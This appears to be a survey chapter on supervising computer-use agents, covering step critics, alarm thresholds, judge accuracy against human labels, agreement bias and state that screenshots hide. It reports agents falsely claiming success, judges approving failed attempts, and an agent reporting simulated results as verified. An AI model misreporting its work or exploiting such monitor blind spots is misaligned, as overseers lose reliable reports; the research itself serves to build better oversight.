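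Sampling alternatives at every step lowered the success rate to 23.5%. The agent ran out of steps in 239 of the 361 tasks, compared with 135 without any intervention. CANDID doesn't solve false claims of success. With this model, they rose slightly, from 97 to 105 tasks, because some attempts that would have ended in a loop now ended in a false claim.

Experiments with coding agents support the same conclusion. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each proposed action. The software sampled and compared alternatives only when the score was low, which happened in under 4% of steps. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the actor, the share of programming tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. When the actor compared alternatives at every step, it solved 75.3% at 3.35 times the original cost.

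The gain is barely larger than the variation between runs, and the cost figure leaves out the small model that scores every step. But a second actor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained about as much, from 72.6% to 74.3%, even though the small model had never trained on its actions.

### Setting the threshold for an alarm

A supervisor that outputs a score needs a threshold, and a false alarm rate that is low per step can still be too high for a whole task. BacktrackAgent's supervisor wrongly flags 3.5% of correct actions. If its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 30% of ten-step attempts that contain no errors.

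Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a way to limit false alarms over an entire attempt. It works with any supervisor that gives a score after each step. The developer needs a set of earlier attempts with their scores and outcomes, and splits it into two parts:

1. With the first part, train a simple classifier for each step $t$. It estimates $g_t$, the probability that an attempt will succeed given all its scores so far.
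2. Convert this into a measure of the evidence that the attempt is failing, where $\pi$ is the overall share of successful attempts:

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

3. For each successful attempt in the second part, record the highest value that $M_t$ ever reached.
4. Set the threshold so high that very few successful attempts would cross it at any point.

$M_t$ estimates the ratio of the scores' probability in a failing attempt to their probability in a successful one. When an attempt is failing, the exact ratio grows fastest on average among a broad class of such measures, so it allows early alarms. The recorded peaks matter because a supervisor checks after every step and can raise a false alarm at any step.

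The developer chooses the acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$ and the risk $\delta$ that the calibration data will be unrepresentative by chance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than a share $\alpha$ of future successful attempts will then set off an alarm. This requires at least

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

successful attempts in the second part. For $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$, that means 59. With exactly 59, the threshold has to be the highest peak among them, so a single unusual attempt can make the supervisor miss many failures. More data allows a lower threshold.

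Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents. It detected more failures than a threshold applied directly to the supervisor's scores. By stopping attempts that were likely to fail, it kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy on one dataset while using 80% of the tokens.

The guarantee applies only to attempts like those in the calibration set, so a new actor or an unfamiliar program requires new calibration data. It doesn't limit how many failures the supervisor misses. It also covers only the first alarm, because if the agent rolls back and tries again, the later scores come from a kind of attempt that the calibration set didn't contain. An alarm means only that the attempt will probably fail, so the agent still has to find the wrong step.

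### What supervision adds to strong agents

The strongest agents make so few mistakes that a supervisor must rarely flag a correct action if it is to break even. If an agent completes 86% of its tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did on OSWorld-Verified, and each task needs 25 correct steps, it would be wrong on only 0.6% of its steps. A supervisor with BacktrackAgent's detection and repair rates would then have to flag fewer than 3 in 1,000 correct actions to avoid doing net harm, and BacktrackAgent flags 35 in 1,000. The requirement is less strict in practice because real agents correct some of their own mistakes, so they can make more errors per step and still complete 86% of their tasks.

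Recent results with strong models come mostly from giving the actor better information. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces openJiuwen, software built around Claude Opus 5 that raised the model's score on OSWorld-Verified to 93.5%, from 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent. The best system on the leaderboard scored 90.2%.

openJiuwen uses ordinary code to monitor the task instead of having a second model judge each action. Before the task starts, the model that will carry it out makes a read-only pass to check that the necessary files and programs exist and to select notes on how to use the programs. During the task, the code tracks remaining steps, unsaved edits and repeated failures. If the same action fails in the same way three times, the code advises the actor to change its approach, and after six failures it blocks the action. Each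 click or keystroke goes through only if the intended window can be brought to the front, and the actor then receives a fresh screenshot of that window. The actor can also read saved files from disk, so in the export task it could open Q3.csv and compare the numbers with the sheet.

When Yu, Zhang and colleagues removed the feedback after each action in 49 tasks, Opus 5 failed two of them, neither because of a missing check. It still checked its work but had to request screenshots itself. On the image-editing tasks, these requests rose from 61 to 195 and the estimated cost rose by 57%. The feedback therefore made checking cheaper, but there is no clear evidence that it made the agent more successful.

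Keeping track of the agent's progress seems to have mattered more. Without the step counts, reminders and blocks, the agent lost five to six points out of 93 on tasks that involve several programs. But the team also changed how many old screenshots the model received, so the effect of each change is unclear.

The overall gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because the team wrote most of the working rules in response to failures it had observed. Without the preparation pass, the agent lost three of 50 tasks, two of them because it didn't know a convention in the notes, such as which folder counts as the current directory. All the scores come from single runs.

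Separate checks have brought smaller gains, as the modules of *VLAA-GUI* did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a modern coding agent completed 106 of 110 tasks with or without an instruction to reflect before running an engineering simulation. Only four tasks failed without the instruction, however, so the test could not have shown a large benefit.

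Extra guidance can make an agent less successful. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a phone agent with a memory of rules from earlier tasks. The rules helped weaker models, but they helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash little and sometimes lowered their success rate. The developers think that strong models recover from confusing screens by exploring, and that the rules discouraged this. A critic that rejects every unexpected action could have the same effect, though MAPLE's rules are not a supervisor.

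None of these experiments used Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They also measure success by completed tasks, which treats all errors alike. If a wrong action does ten times as much damage as a spoiled correct one, BacktrackAgent's rates give a break-even point of 0.8% instead of 7.4%. Checking before payments, deletions and messages can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent would complete slightly more tasks without it.

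## How accurate supervisors are against human labels

The formula for the net gain includes two rates that describe the supervisor's accuracy, the share of wrong actions it flags and the share of correct ones it rejects. Researchers measure these rates by comparing a model's verdicts on an agent's work with human labels. Some tests cover single steps and others cover whole tasks. Single steps have proved harder to judge, but a supervisor has to judge them to undo a wrong click.

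### Key steps in OSWorld attempts

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, uses 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks by seven agents with success rates between 25.9% and 50.8%. The annotators labeled only the steps that mattered most, 182 good actions and 164 bad ones. The good actions advance the task a lot without being the obvious choice, and the bad ones look reasonable but do a lot of damage. The annotators mostly left out redundant actions, which they found hard to identify reliably.

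Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, added newer models and a method of their own. Both papers score judges mainly on recognizing good actions. The table restates the results for errors:

| Judge | What it sees | Bad actions flagged | Flags that are correct | F1 | Good actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steps so far | 50.0% | 49.4% | 49.7% | 46.2% |
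| GLM-4.5V | Steps so far | 44.5% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | Whole attempt | 67.7% | 64.2% | 65.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | Steps so far | 61.6% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Whole attempt | 86.0% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 35.2% |
| Shang and colleagues' method | Whole attempt | 73.2% | 85.1% | 78.7% | 11.5% |

A supervisor checking actions during a task sees only the steps so far, so GPT-5's first row is the closest to what it could achieve. In that row, GPT-5 missed about four in ten bad actions. When it saw the whole attempt, it caught many more but also flagged over a third of the good actions. Hindsight explains only part of this difference, because the prompt for whole attempts is also stricter and has the judge look for redundant steps and the first error.

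Shang and colleagues use hindsight more selectively. Their method divides an attempt into groups of consecutive actions with the same subgoal, such as filling in a save dialog. It judges each action in light of the later ones in its group, then reconsiders each group in light of all the others. This raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 67.3% to 81.2%. Accuracy was 73.4% when fixed windows of five screenshots replaced the groups. The method suits training better than live supervision because it needs the finished attempt.

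The Youtu-Agent Team also tried combining three judges and accepting a verdict only if all three agreed. With this rule, 85.1% of the flags were correct. But the judges agreed on only about 45% of the steps, and together they flagged 24.4% of the bad actions.

### A label for every step

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAStepBench, a benchmark in which people labeled every step the agent executed. It has 278 tasks in 177 applications on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web. Only about 500 of its 5,634 steps are wrong, a proportion closer to what a supervisor would face in use.

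Their own judge, SeekJudge, splits the work among four roles. The first writes a few lines about what changed at each step, and the second identifies which element each click hit. Their notes form a text timeline of the attempt. The third role reads the timeline and, when it needs more evidence, asks the fourth a question about one screenshot. This can repeat for up to eight rounds before the verdict. Without the questions, the F1 score for finding wrong steps fell from 45.7% to 38.7%, so the timeline alone leaves out details that matter.

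Most judges in the comparison found fewer than half of the wrong steps. The last two columns of this table are estimates, based on 500 wrong steps:

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged | Flags that are correct | F1 | Right steps flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, large models | 43.0% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 4% | 91% |
| Shang and colleagues' method | 57.0% | 30.9% | 40.1% | 12% | 85% |
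| SeekJudge-9B | 33.1% | 44.5% | 38.0% | 4% | 90% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 49.5% | 37.9% | 3% | 91% |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6% | 66.7% | 21.2% | 1% | 92% |
| Approving every step | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Flagging every step | 100% | 9% | 16% | 100% | 9% |

CUAJudge is an earlier design that reads many screenshots in one call. It doesn't give verdicts on individual steps, so Wan and colleagues got these by giving the same models SeekJudge's step prompt.

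### Why accuracy misleads when errors are rare

A judge that approves all 5,634 steps is right on 5,134 of them (91%) but catches none of the 500 errors. SeekJudge with large models catches about 215 of the errors and raises about 226 false alarms. Its total of 511 mistakes is slightly more than the 500 made by approving everything. The most accurate judge in the table, CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B, catches only one in eight of the wrong steps.

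The F1 score avoids this problem because it ignores the correct steps that a judge approves. With precision $P$ and recall $R$ of error detection, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

But F1 also depends on how common errors are. Flagging every step gives an F1 of 64% on CUARewardBench, where nearly half of the labeled actions are bad, and 16% on CUAStepBench. The best scores on the two benchmarks, 78.7% and 45.7%, are therefore not comparable.

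As with OS-Oracle's critic, a larger share of flags are false alarms when errors are rarer, and this explains much of the difference. Suppose GPT-5 flagged 61.6% of wrong steps and 7.7% of right ones, as in the first test, but only 89 of 1,000 steps were wrong, as on CUAStepBench. It would catch 55 errors and raise 70 false alarms, so 44% of its flags would be correct instead of 87.8%. That is close to SeekJudge's figures. If the actor were wrong on only 0.6% of its steps, the rate estimated earlier for a strong agent, about one flag in twenty would be correct. The real figures may be better, because ordinary correct steps are probably easier to recognize than the non-obvious ones in *CUARewardBench*.

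F1 also doesn't help much in choosing a judge. With large models, Shang and colleagues' method has a lower F1 than SeekJudge, but it finds 57% of the errors instead of 43%. It also wrongly flags about three times as many correct steps, so it would be the better choice before a payment, while SeekJudge would be better for ordinary clicks.

### Whole tasks and the choice of hard cases

On *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V judged 80.1% of whole tasks and 66.9% of key steps correctly under the same prompt. The final screen often contains more evidence than the screen after a single click, although the annotators had also picked bad steps that looked reasonable. The Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 of the model's wrong verdicts on whole tasks. In 19 the model identified the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, and in 16 it misread the screen. For example, it accepted a line of text as struck through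 when the agent had missed the last few characters. In another case, the agent had to enlarge the text on the screen but magnified the whole screen instead. The model accepted this because it lacked the information that Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size.

The cases in CUAStepBench are hard for people too. An expert who took no part in the labeling judged all 278 attempts from the same material as the models and had an F1 score of 82.2% for recognizing successful attempts. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored 77.9%, and SeekJudge with large models scored 74.9%. GPT-5.5 in Codex may have had a small advantage because the same setup had audited the labels, and the annotators corrected 12 of them as a result.

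Part of the difficulty comes from how Wan and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran SeekJudge on a larger pool and kept the attempts for which it was confident of neither success nor failure. This removes easy cases, which lowers every judge's score. It also removes cases that SeekJudge would have got confidently wrong, which could have favored it. There is no sign that it did, since the small version of SeekJudge led CUAJudge by 14.0 points on AgentRewardBench, a set of web attempts that other researchers selected, and by only 5.7 on CUAStepBench.

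In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of hard cases directly. They had people record pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions so that a recording of competent work no longer matched its request. In the export task, this would mean pairing a recording of somebody exporting Q2 with a request for Q3. Half of the recordings have more than about 120 steps. Three models each judged every case eight times, and cases with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard set.

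The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets 50%:

| Judge | Easier set | Hard set | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 92.6% | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 86.3% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% |
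| Qwen 3.6 27B, single call | 96.0% | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 94.6% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools | 87.7% | 52.2% | 43.2% | 61.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like a good judge on the easier set but does little better than guessing on the hard one. The judges also rank differently on the two sets. Judges with similar total scores can make different mistakes. Qwen accepts nearly four in ten of the failures, while Gemini rejects a third of the successes. Tools that let a judge open screenshots selectively helped GPT-5.5 but lowered Qwen's score from 77.6% to 70.4%.

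### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft researchers describe a more elaborate judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. According to Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, it works as follows:

1. From the task alone, without seeing the attempt, a model writes a list of separate success criteria.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
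3. It extracts the evidence from these screenshots and drops criteria that don't apply, such as what to buy if the first choice is sold out.
4. It scores the criteria once from the record of actions and again with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screen contradicts.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
6. It gives two verdicts, one on the process and one on the outcome.

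The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, with no deduction for obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a password gets a good process score, even though the outcome is marked as a failure.

The researchers informally estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement during development. An earlier version added requirements that were not in the task. When the task was to find a concert and some songs by its performers, that version also required a ticket price and web links, and it graded a successful attempt as a failure.

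The team tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 attempts by Microsoft's agent Fara-7B. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 of them, and annotators from the company Browserbase labeled the other 106. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Each cell gives the result for the Microsoft labels and then for the Browserbase labels:

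| Judge | Model | Agreement on outcome, κ | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

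Running two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on the Universal Verifier's model made them accept fewer failed attempts but reject more successful ones. Their agreement with human labels rose in three of the four comparisons and fell in the other, and it stayed well below the Universal Verifier's. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the model. However, the Universal Verifier rejects almost a third of successful attempts. That is acceptable when selecting training data, but a completion check with this rate would often send an agent back to a task it had already finished.

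Two other experiments support extracting evidence before judging. Wan and colleagues took 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always gave the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, the F1 score of CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68% to 61%, because the judge accepted more failed attempts. Adding meaningless images didn't have this effect. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge model agreed with people in 89% to 97% of cases when given extracted evidence, and in 58% to 72% when given the raw screenshots.

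### How well people agree with each other

The Browserbase annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then again after reading its reasoning. The verifier's agreement with them rose from 0.39 in the first round to 0.63 in the second, while two annotators working independently agreed at 0.57. The first-round result doesn't support Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

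Annotators changed about 17% of their outcome judgments in the second round, nearly all from success to failure. They may have deferred to a confident explanation, but some of the corrections were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had trusted the agent's careful procedure.

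Agreement was lower on process than on outcome. The verifier's kappa for process was 0.59 with the Microsoft labels and 0.43 with the Browserbase labels, and agreement between two annotators was only 0.36 to 0.45, depending on the measure. Judging whether a user got the right product is a narrower task than judging whether the agent acted sensibly along the way. A supervisor that judges steps has the same difficulty, since people may disagree about whether a detour was a mistake.

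Agreement can be higher when the requirements are specific. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a model and two annotators checked whether agents on Windows had passed 518 stated checkpoints, and the model's kappa with the annotators' consensus was 0.87. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), people who marked each item on a list of requirements agreed with each other on full completion at 0.77 to 0.88. The tasks differ from the Universal Verifier's, so specific requirements may not fully explain the higher agreement.

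### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) use "agreement bias" to mean a model's tendency to accept what an agent did and find reasons for it. They had 14 model configurations judge about 1,300 attempts at OSWorld tasks and VisualWebArena web tasks. The judges received the screenshots and actions but not the agent's explanations. The labels came from the benchmarks' scripts, some of which the team had corrected. On a separate set of web attempts, the corrected scripts matched human judgments almost perfectly.

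The judges accepted 80% to 96% of the successful attempts but rejected only 34% to 78% of the failed ones. In one example, the user wanted to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product and added the first result to the cart without comparing prices or checking out. The judge approved the attempt and wrote a justification. In another case, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the attempt supported.

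Common remedies did little to reduce the judges' bias toward accepting failures. Taking a majority vote over several answers didn't help much because most of the answers shared the bias. The team also tried 28 ways of asking for a verdict. Judges accepted somewhat fewer failures when they had "partial success" as a third option than when they had only two options. Reasoning models did better but still accepted many failures.

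The newest judges don't all lean this way. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 90% of the failures in the hard set but accepted only about 70% of the successes. Using GPT-5.2 also made the two older web judges stricter. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular model and prompt tend to accept failures or reject successes.

### Describing success before looking at the attempt

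The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, uses two model calls. In the first, the model receives the instruction $g$ and the starting screen $s_0$ and describes what a good attempt would involve. In the second, it judges the attempt $\tau$ with this description $k$ in front of it:

$$k = M(g, s_0), \qquad \text{verdict} = M(g, \tau, k)$$

For the export task, the description might include selecting the Q3 tab before saving. The model writes the description before it sees an attempt, so that it can't tailor the description to excuse that attempt. The Universal Verifier's criteria and the list that VLAA-GUI's actor writes at the start of a task serve the same purpose.

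The second call rejected many more failures, at the price of some additional false alarms:

| Judge | Failures rejected | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

Some of the new false alarms are arguably correct. If the agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest product, the script counts the purchase as a success, but the judge flags it because the agent never compared prices.

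The method also helped when the judge supervised agents as they worked. On OSWorld, UI-TARS completed 22% of the tasks alone, 24% with an ordinary judge and 27% with the two-call version. On VisualWebArena, another agent completed 45% alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-call version, though it used 2.2 times as many tokens as without a judge. The judge wrongly objected in 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent still completed nearly all of them, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure.

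The two-call method can't correct misreadings of the screen, which the team found caused many of the remaining errors. The gain was smaller for GPT-5, which started with less bias. The same model writes the description and the verdict, so if it hasn't learned that a CSV export saves only the active sheet, the description won't mention the tab.

### Whether the actor and its supervisor make the same mistakes

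A wrong action gets through if the actor makes the mistake and the supervisor misses it:

$$P(\text{error gets through}) = P(\text{actor wrong}) \times P(\text{supervisor misses it} \mid \text{actor wrong})$$

The second factor, the share of its own actor's errors that a supervisor misses, is the one to measure, and it may be much higher than the supervisor's average miss rate. If a supervisor misses 40% of errors in general but 80% of its own actor's errors, twice as many get through as you would expect from its test results.

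A supervisor and the agent it checks probably make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they tend to give the same wrong answer. This was more common between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Using the best available model from another company as the supervisor therefore removes only some of the shared mistakes.

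Strong judges often make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the wrong verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. A second judge from another developer could catch many of the first one's mistakes, but it would add false alarms of its own.

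Some errors come from misunderstanding the task, and a stronger model may repeat them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaced its judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra was better at finding the relevant evidence, but both models accepted a database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired database. Both also rejected a correct program because it imported a standard module and the task had named only three other libraries.

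In the experiments on agreement bias, using a different model as the judge did not eliminate the bias. Most of the attempts came from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rejected 55% of the failures when it served as the judge, in the middle of the range for all judges. Of two models from another developer, GPT-4.1 rejected 64% and GPT-4.1 Mini only 40%. The judge's strength seems to have mattered more than how closely it was related to the agent's model.

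The information a supervisor reads may matter as much as the model it uses. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on this evidence in 60 of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

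A supervisor that receives only the actor's summary would have the same blind spot whatever model it runs on. Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They didn't rerun the agents with such a judge, so this figure is an estimate. A language model did all the annotation, and the tasks were mostly questions and programming problems rather than work in desktop programs. The equivalent for a desktop agent would be a supervisor that receives the original instruction and the screenshots from before each action, but not the actor's account of what it has done.

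## Errors that screenshots and metadata do not reveal

A better model misreads fewer screenshots, but it can't judge what the screen doesn't show. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and the two look the same until somebody changes one of the cells being added up. As *StateAct* points out, two different states of the computer, $x$ and $x'$, can produce the same screen:

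$$\mathrm{render}(x) = \mathrm{render}(x'), \qquad x \neq x'$$

If the user asked for a formula, one of these states is a success and the other a failure. A judge that sees only this screen has to give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them however accurately it reads the screen. An earlier screenshot may help if it shows what the actor typed. Selecting the cell would also reveal the formula, but then the judge has to operate the program.

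### Files and settings behind the screen

In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 321 attempts at desktop tasks on Ubuntu and sorted them by the evidence a judge needs. For 192 attempts, the judge has to inspect a file the agent produced. For another 89, it has to check a setting or other state that isn't on the screen. Only 40 can typically be judged from the interface. The team wanted a benchmark that stresses hidden evidence, so ordinary office work may contain a larger share of cases that can be judged from the screen.

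Exporting sheet Q2 under the name Q3.csv belongs to the largest group. Comparing the file with sheet Q3 exposes the error if the supervisor uses the right copy of the sheet. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) explains that a program shows its own copy of an open document, which can differ from the one on disk. If the user has edited Q3 since the last save, a correct export contains the new numbers while the workbook on disk still has the old ones, so comparing the two raises a false alarm.

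The paper therefore matches the evidence to the kind of result. The agent should read the saved file to check a file, read the value back from the application to check an exact value inside it, and take a full-size screenshot to check anything that depends on appearance. It must collect all of this evidence after the last change.

Shi and colleagues' own judge first lists the conditions that a successful attempt must meet, then checks each one with system commands, tools that read documents, or the interface itself. It agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 86.9% of the attempts. However, it counts an attempt as successful if more than 80% of the conditions hold, so an attempt can fail one of six conditions and still pass. For the export, the judge would accept the wrong sheet if the file existed and its name, type, folder and column headings were right, so a completion check should require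 every condition to hold.

### Scripts that read the application's state

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge gains from reading the state directly. They had people judge 120 finished attempts at desktop tasks, then scored the same attempts automatically in two ways. One used scripts that read databases, saved files or the application's programming interface. The other used a model that selected the most relevant steps and could request more screenshots. Both used the same checklist.

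The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the model matched it on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3% for the scripts and 92.2% for the model. But the benchmark's tasks have 6.9 items on average, and one wrong item can change the verdict on the whole task.

The model's mistakes tended to involve details that take up little of the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both into one. The grid lines are thin, so the result looks about right. In other attempts, the agent changed a field inside a collapsed panel or left an error message in a part of the terminal that had scrolled out of view.

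Before the team debugged them, though, the scripts' verdicts matched people's on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, so more than half of their final lead over the model came from repairs. To find faults, the team ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the scripts' results with a model's verdicts. The results differed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. In the photo program darktable, for example, an agent had correctly tagged three pictures, but the script searched for the tags in a database file that no longer contained them. It treated the failed query as a missing tag and marked four of ten requirements as unmet.

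The comparison also favors scripts, because the benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that scripts couldn't fully check. A person or model has to write and maintain these scripts for each application. That makes sense for a company whose agent uses the same five programs every day, but less so for a general assistant.

### Metadata that is missing, stale or at odds with the pixels

Reading part of the state from control metadata takes less computation, but metadata can also mislead a supervisor. Some controls may have no metadata, and such undetected controls caused most failures of UFO²'s base version on Windows Agent Arena. Metadata may also list every element without showing how they are related. In the diagram program Draw.io, a script can find every box and arrow and still be unable to determine whether an arrow connects the two boxes the user meant.

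Metadata can also be out of date. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500 from the page, but while its model is generating the next action, the site raises the price to $700. The Buy button hasn't moved and is still enabled. A supervisor that checks the purchase against the earlier copy of the page's element tree will approve it.

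The metadata and the pixels can also contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues note that a panel can cover part of a page while the element tree stays unchanged. The tree still lists a button under the panel, but a click at its position lands on the panel. The pixels are right in this case, although the metadata would be the better source for a file name cut off by a narrow column. A supervisor that compares the two can detect a conflict, but it must check the live page or program again to resolve it.

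### VAGEN, which starts with the cheapest evidence

A supervisor doesn't have to settle for the evidence it receives. VAGEN, the system in Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Reward Modeling*, can investigate a finished attempt in three stages:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of what the actor did. The summary leaves out the actor's plans, which may be mistaken. If the evidence is clear, VAGEN gives its verdict.
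2. If it isn't, VAGEN calls up earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If these don't settle the matter either, it inspects the live machine with shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard.

The final screenshot would probably not show whether the export was correct. The screenshot taken before the click on Save might show which tab was selected, and if it didn't, VAGEN could open Q3.csv.

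Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 attempts at OSWorld-Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the actor and as the model behind every judge. The share of failures accepted is worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Accuracy against human labels | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sees the final screenshot | 73.8% | 23% | 27% |
| Model that sees the last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 24% | 11% |
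| ProRe, an earlier judge that relies mostly on probing | 87.3% | 19% | 9% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 11% | 5% |

More screenshots helped the judge recognize successes but not failures. VAGEN roughly halved the share of failures accepted. It did about as well (93.4%) on attempts by the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The benchmark's scripts provided the initial labels, and two annotators then reviewed the attempts that the scripts had rejected. They agreed that 34 of Sonnet's rejected attempts were successes. In one, the photo was saved as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only other spellings of the mountain's name.

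The team also tested VAGEN with parts removed, measuring accuracy against the uncorrected scripts, which lowers all the figures. The full system scored 83.1%, compared with 78.5% without any access to the live machine, 79.4% without the mouse and keyboard, and 82.0% without commands and code. Clicking through the interface therefore contributed most of the gain from live access. Commands mainly reduced the number of steps, from 19.7 to 17.4.

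Even at 17.4 steps, the check took about 60% as many steps as the actor's attempt at the task, which averaged 28.5. A check that long can be worthwhile once, at the end, but hardly after each click. VAGEN also judges only whole attempts, so it doesn't identify the step where a mistake occurred.

### VeriCUA, which learns what to check and when to stop

A model can have good tools and still use them poorly. In an example from *VeriCUA*, a user wants notes on every slide of a presentation. A judge based on GPT-5.4 requests a slide-by-slide comparison and never reaches a verdict, while VeriCUA looks for a slide without notes and stops when it finds one.

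VeriCUA uses two models, the Judge and the Probe, to determine whether an attempt succeeded. The Judge writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The attempt fails if any check is violated and succeeds if all are satisfied. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, which operates the interface for up to 15 steps and returns screenshots with its findings. The Judge can send checks to the Probe up to twice.

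Only the Judge is trained. It first imitates about 1,270 verifications by a larger model, then learns by reinforcement from its own. The reward depends on whether the verdict is right and whether the Judge used the Probe:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still undecided | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the Judge would be right with probability $p$ if it answered now and with probability $q$ after probing. Answering now has an expected reward of $1.7p - 0.7$, and probing has one of $q - 0.3$. It should therefore answer now only if

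$$p > \frac{q + 0.4}{1.7}$$

If probing leads to a correct verdict 90% of the time, the Judge should probe whenever its confidence is below about 76%. A developer could raise this threshold before a payment by increasing the penalty for a wrong verdict reached without probing.

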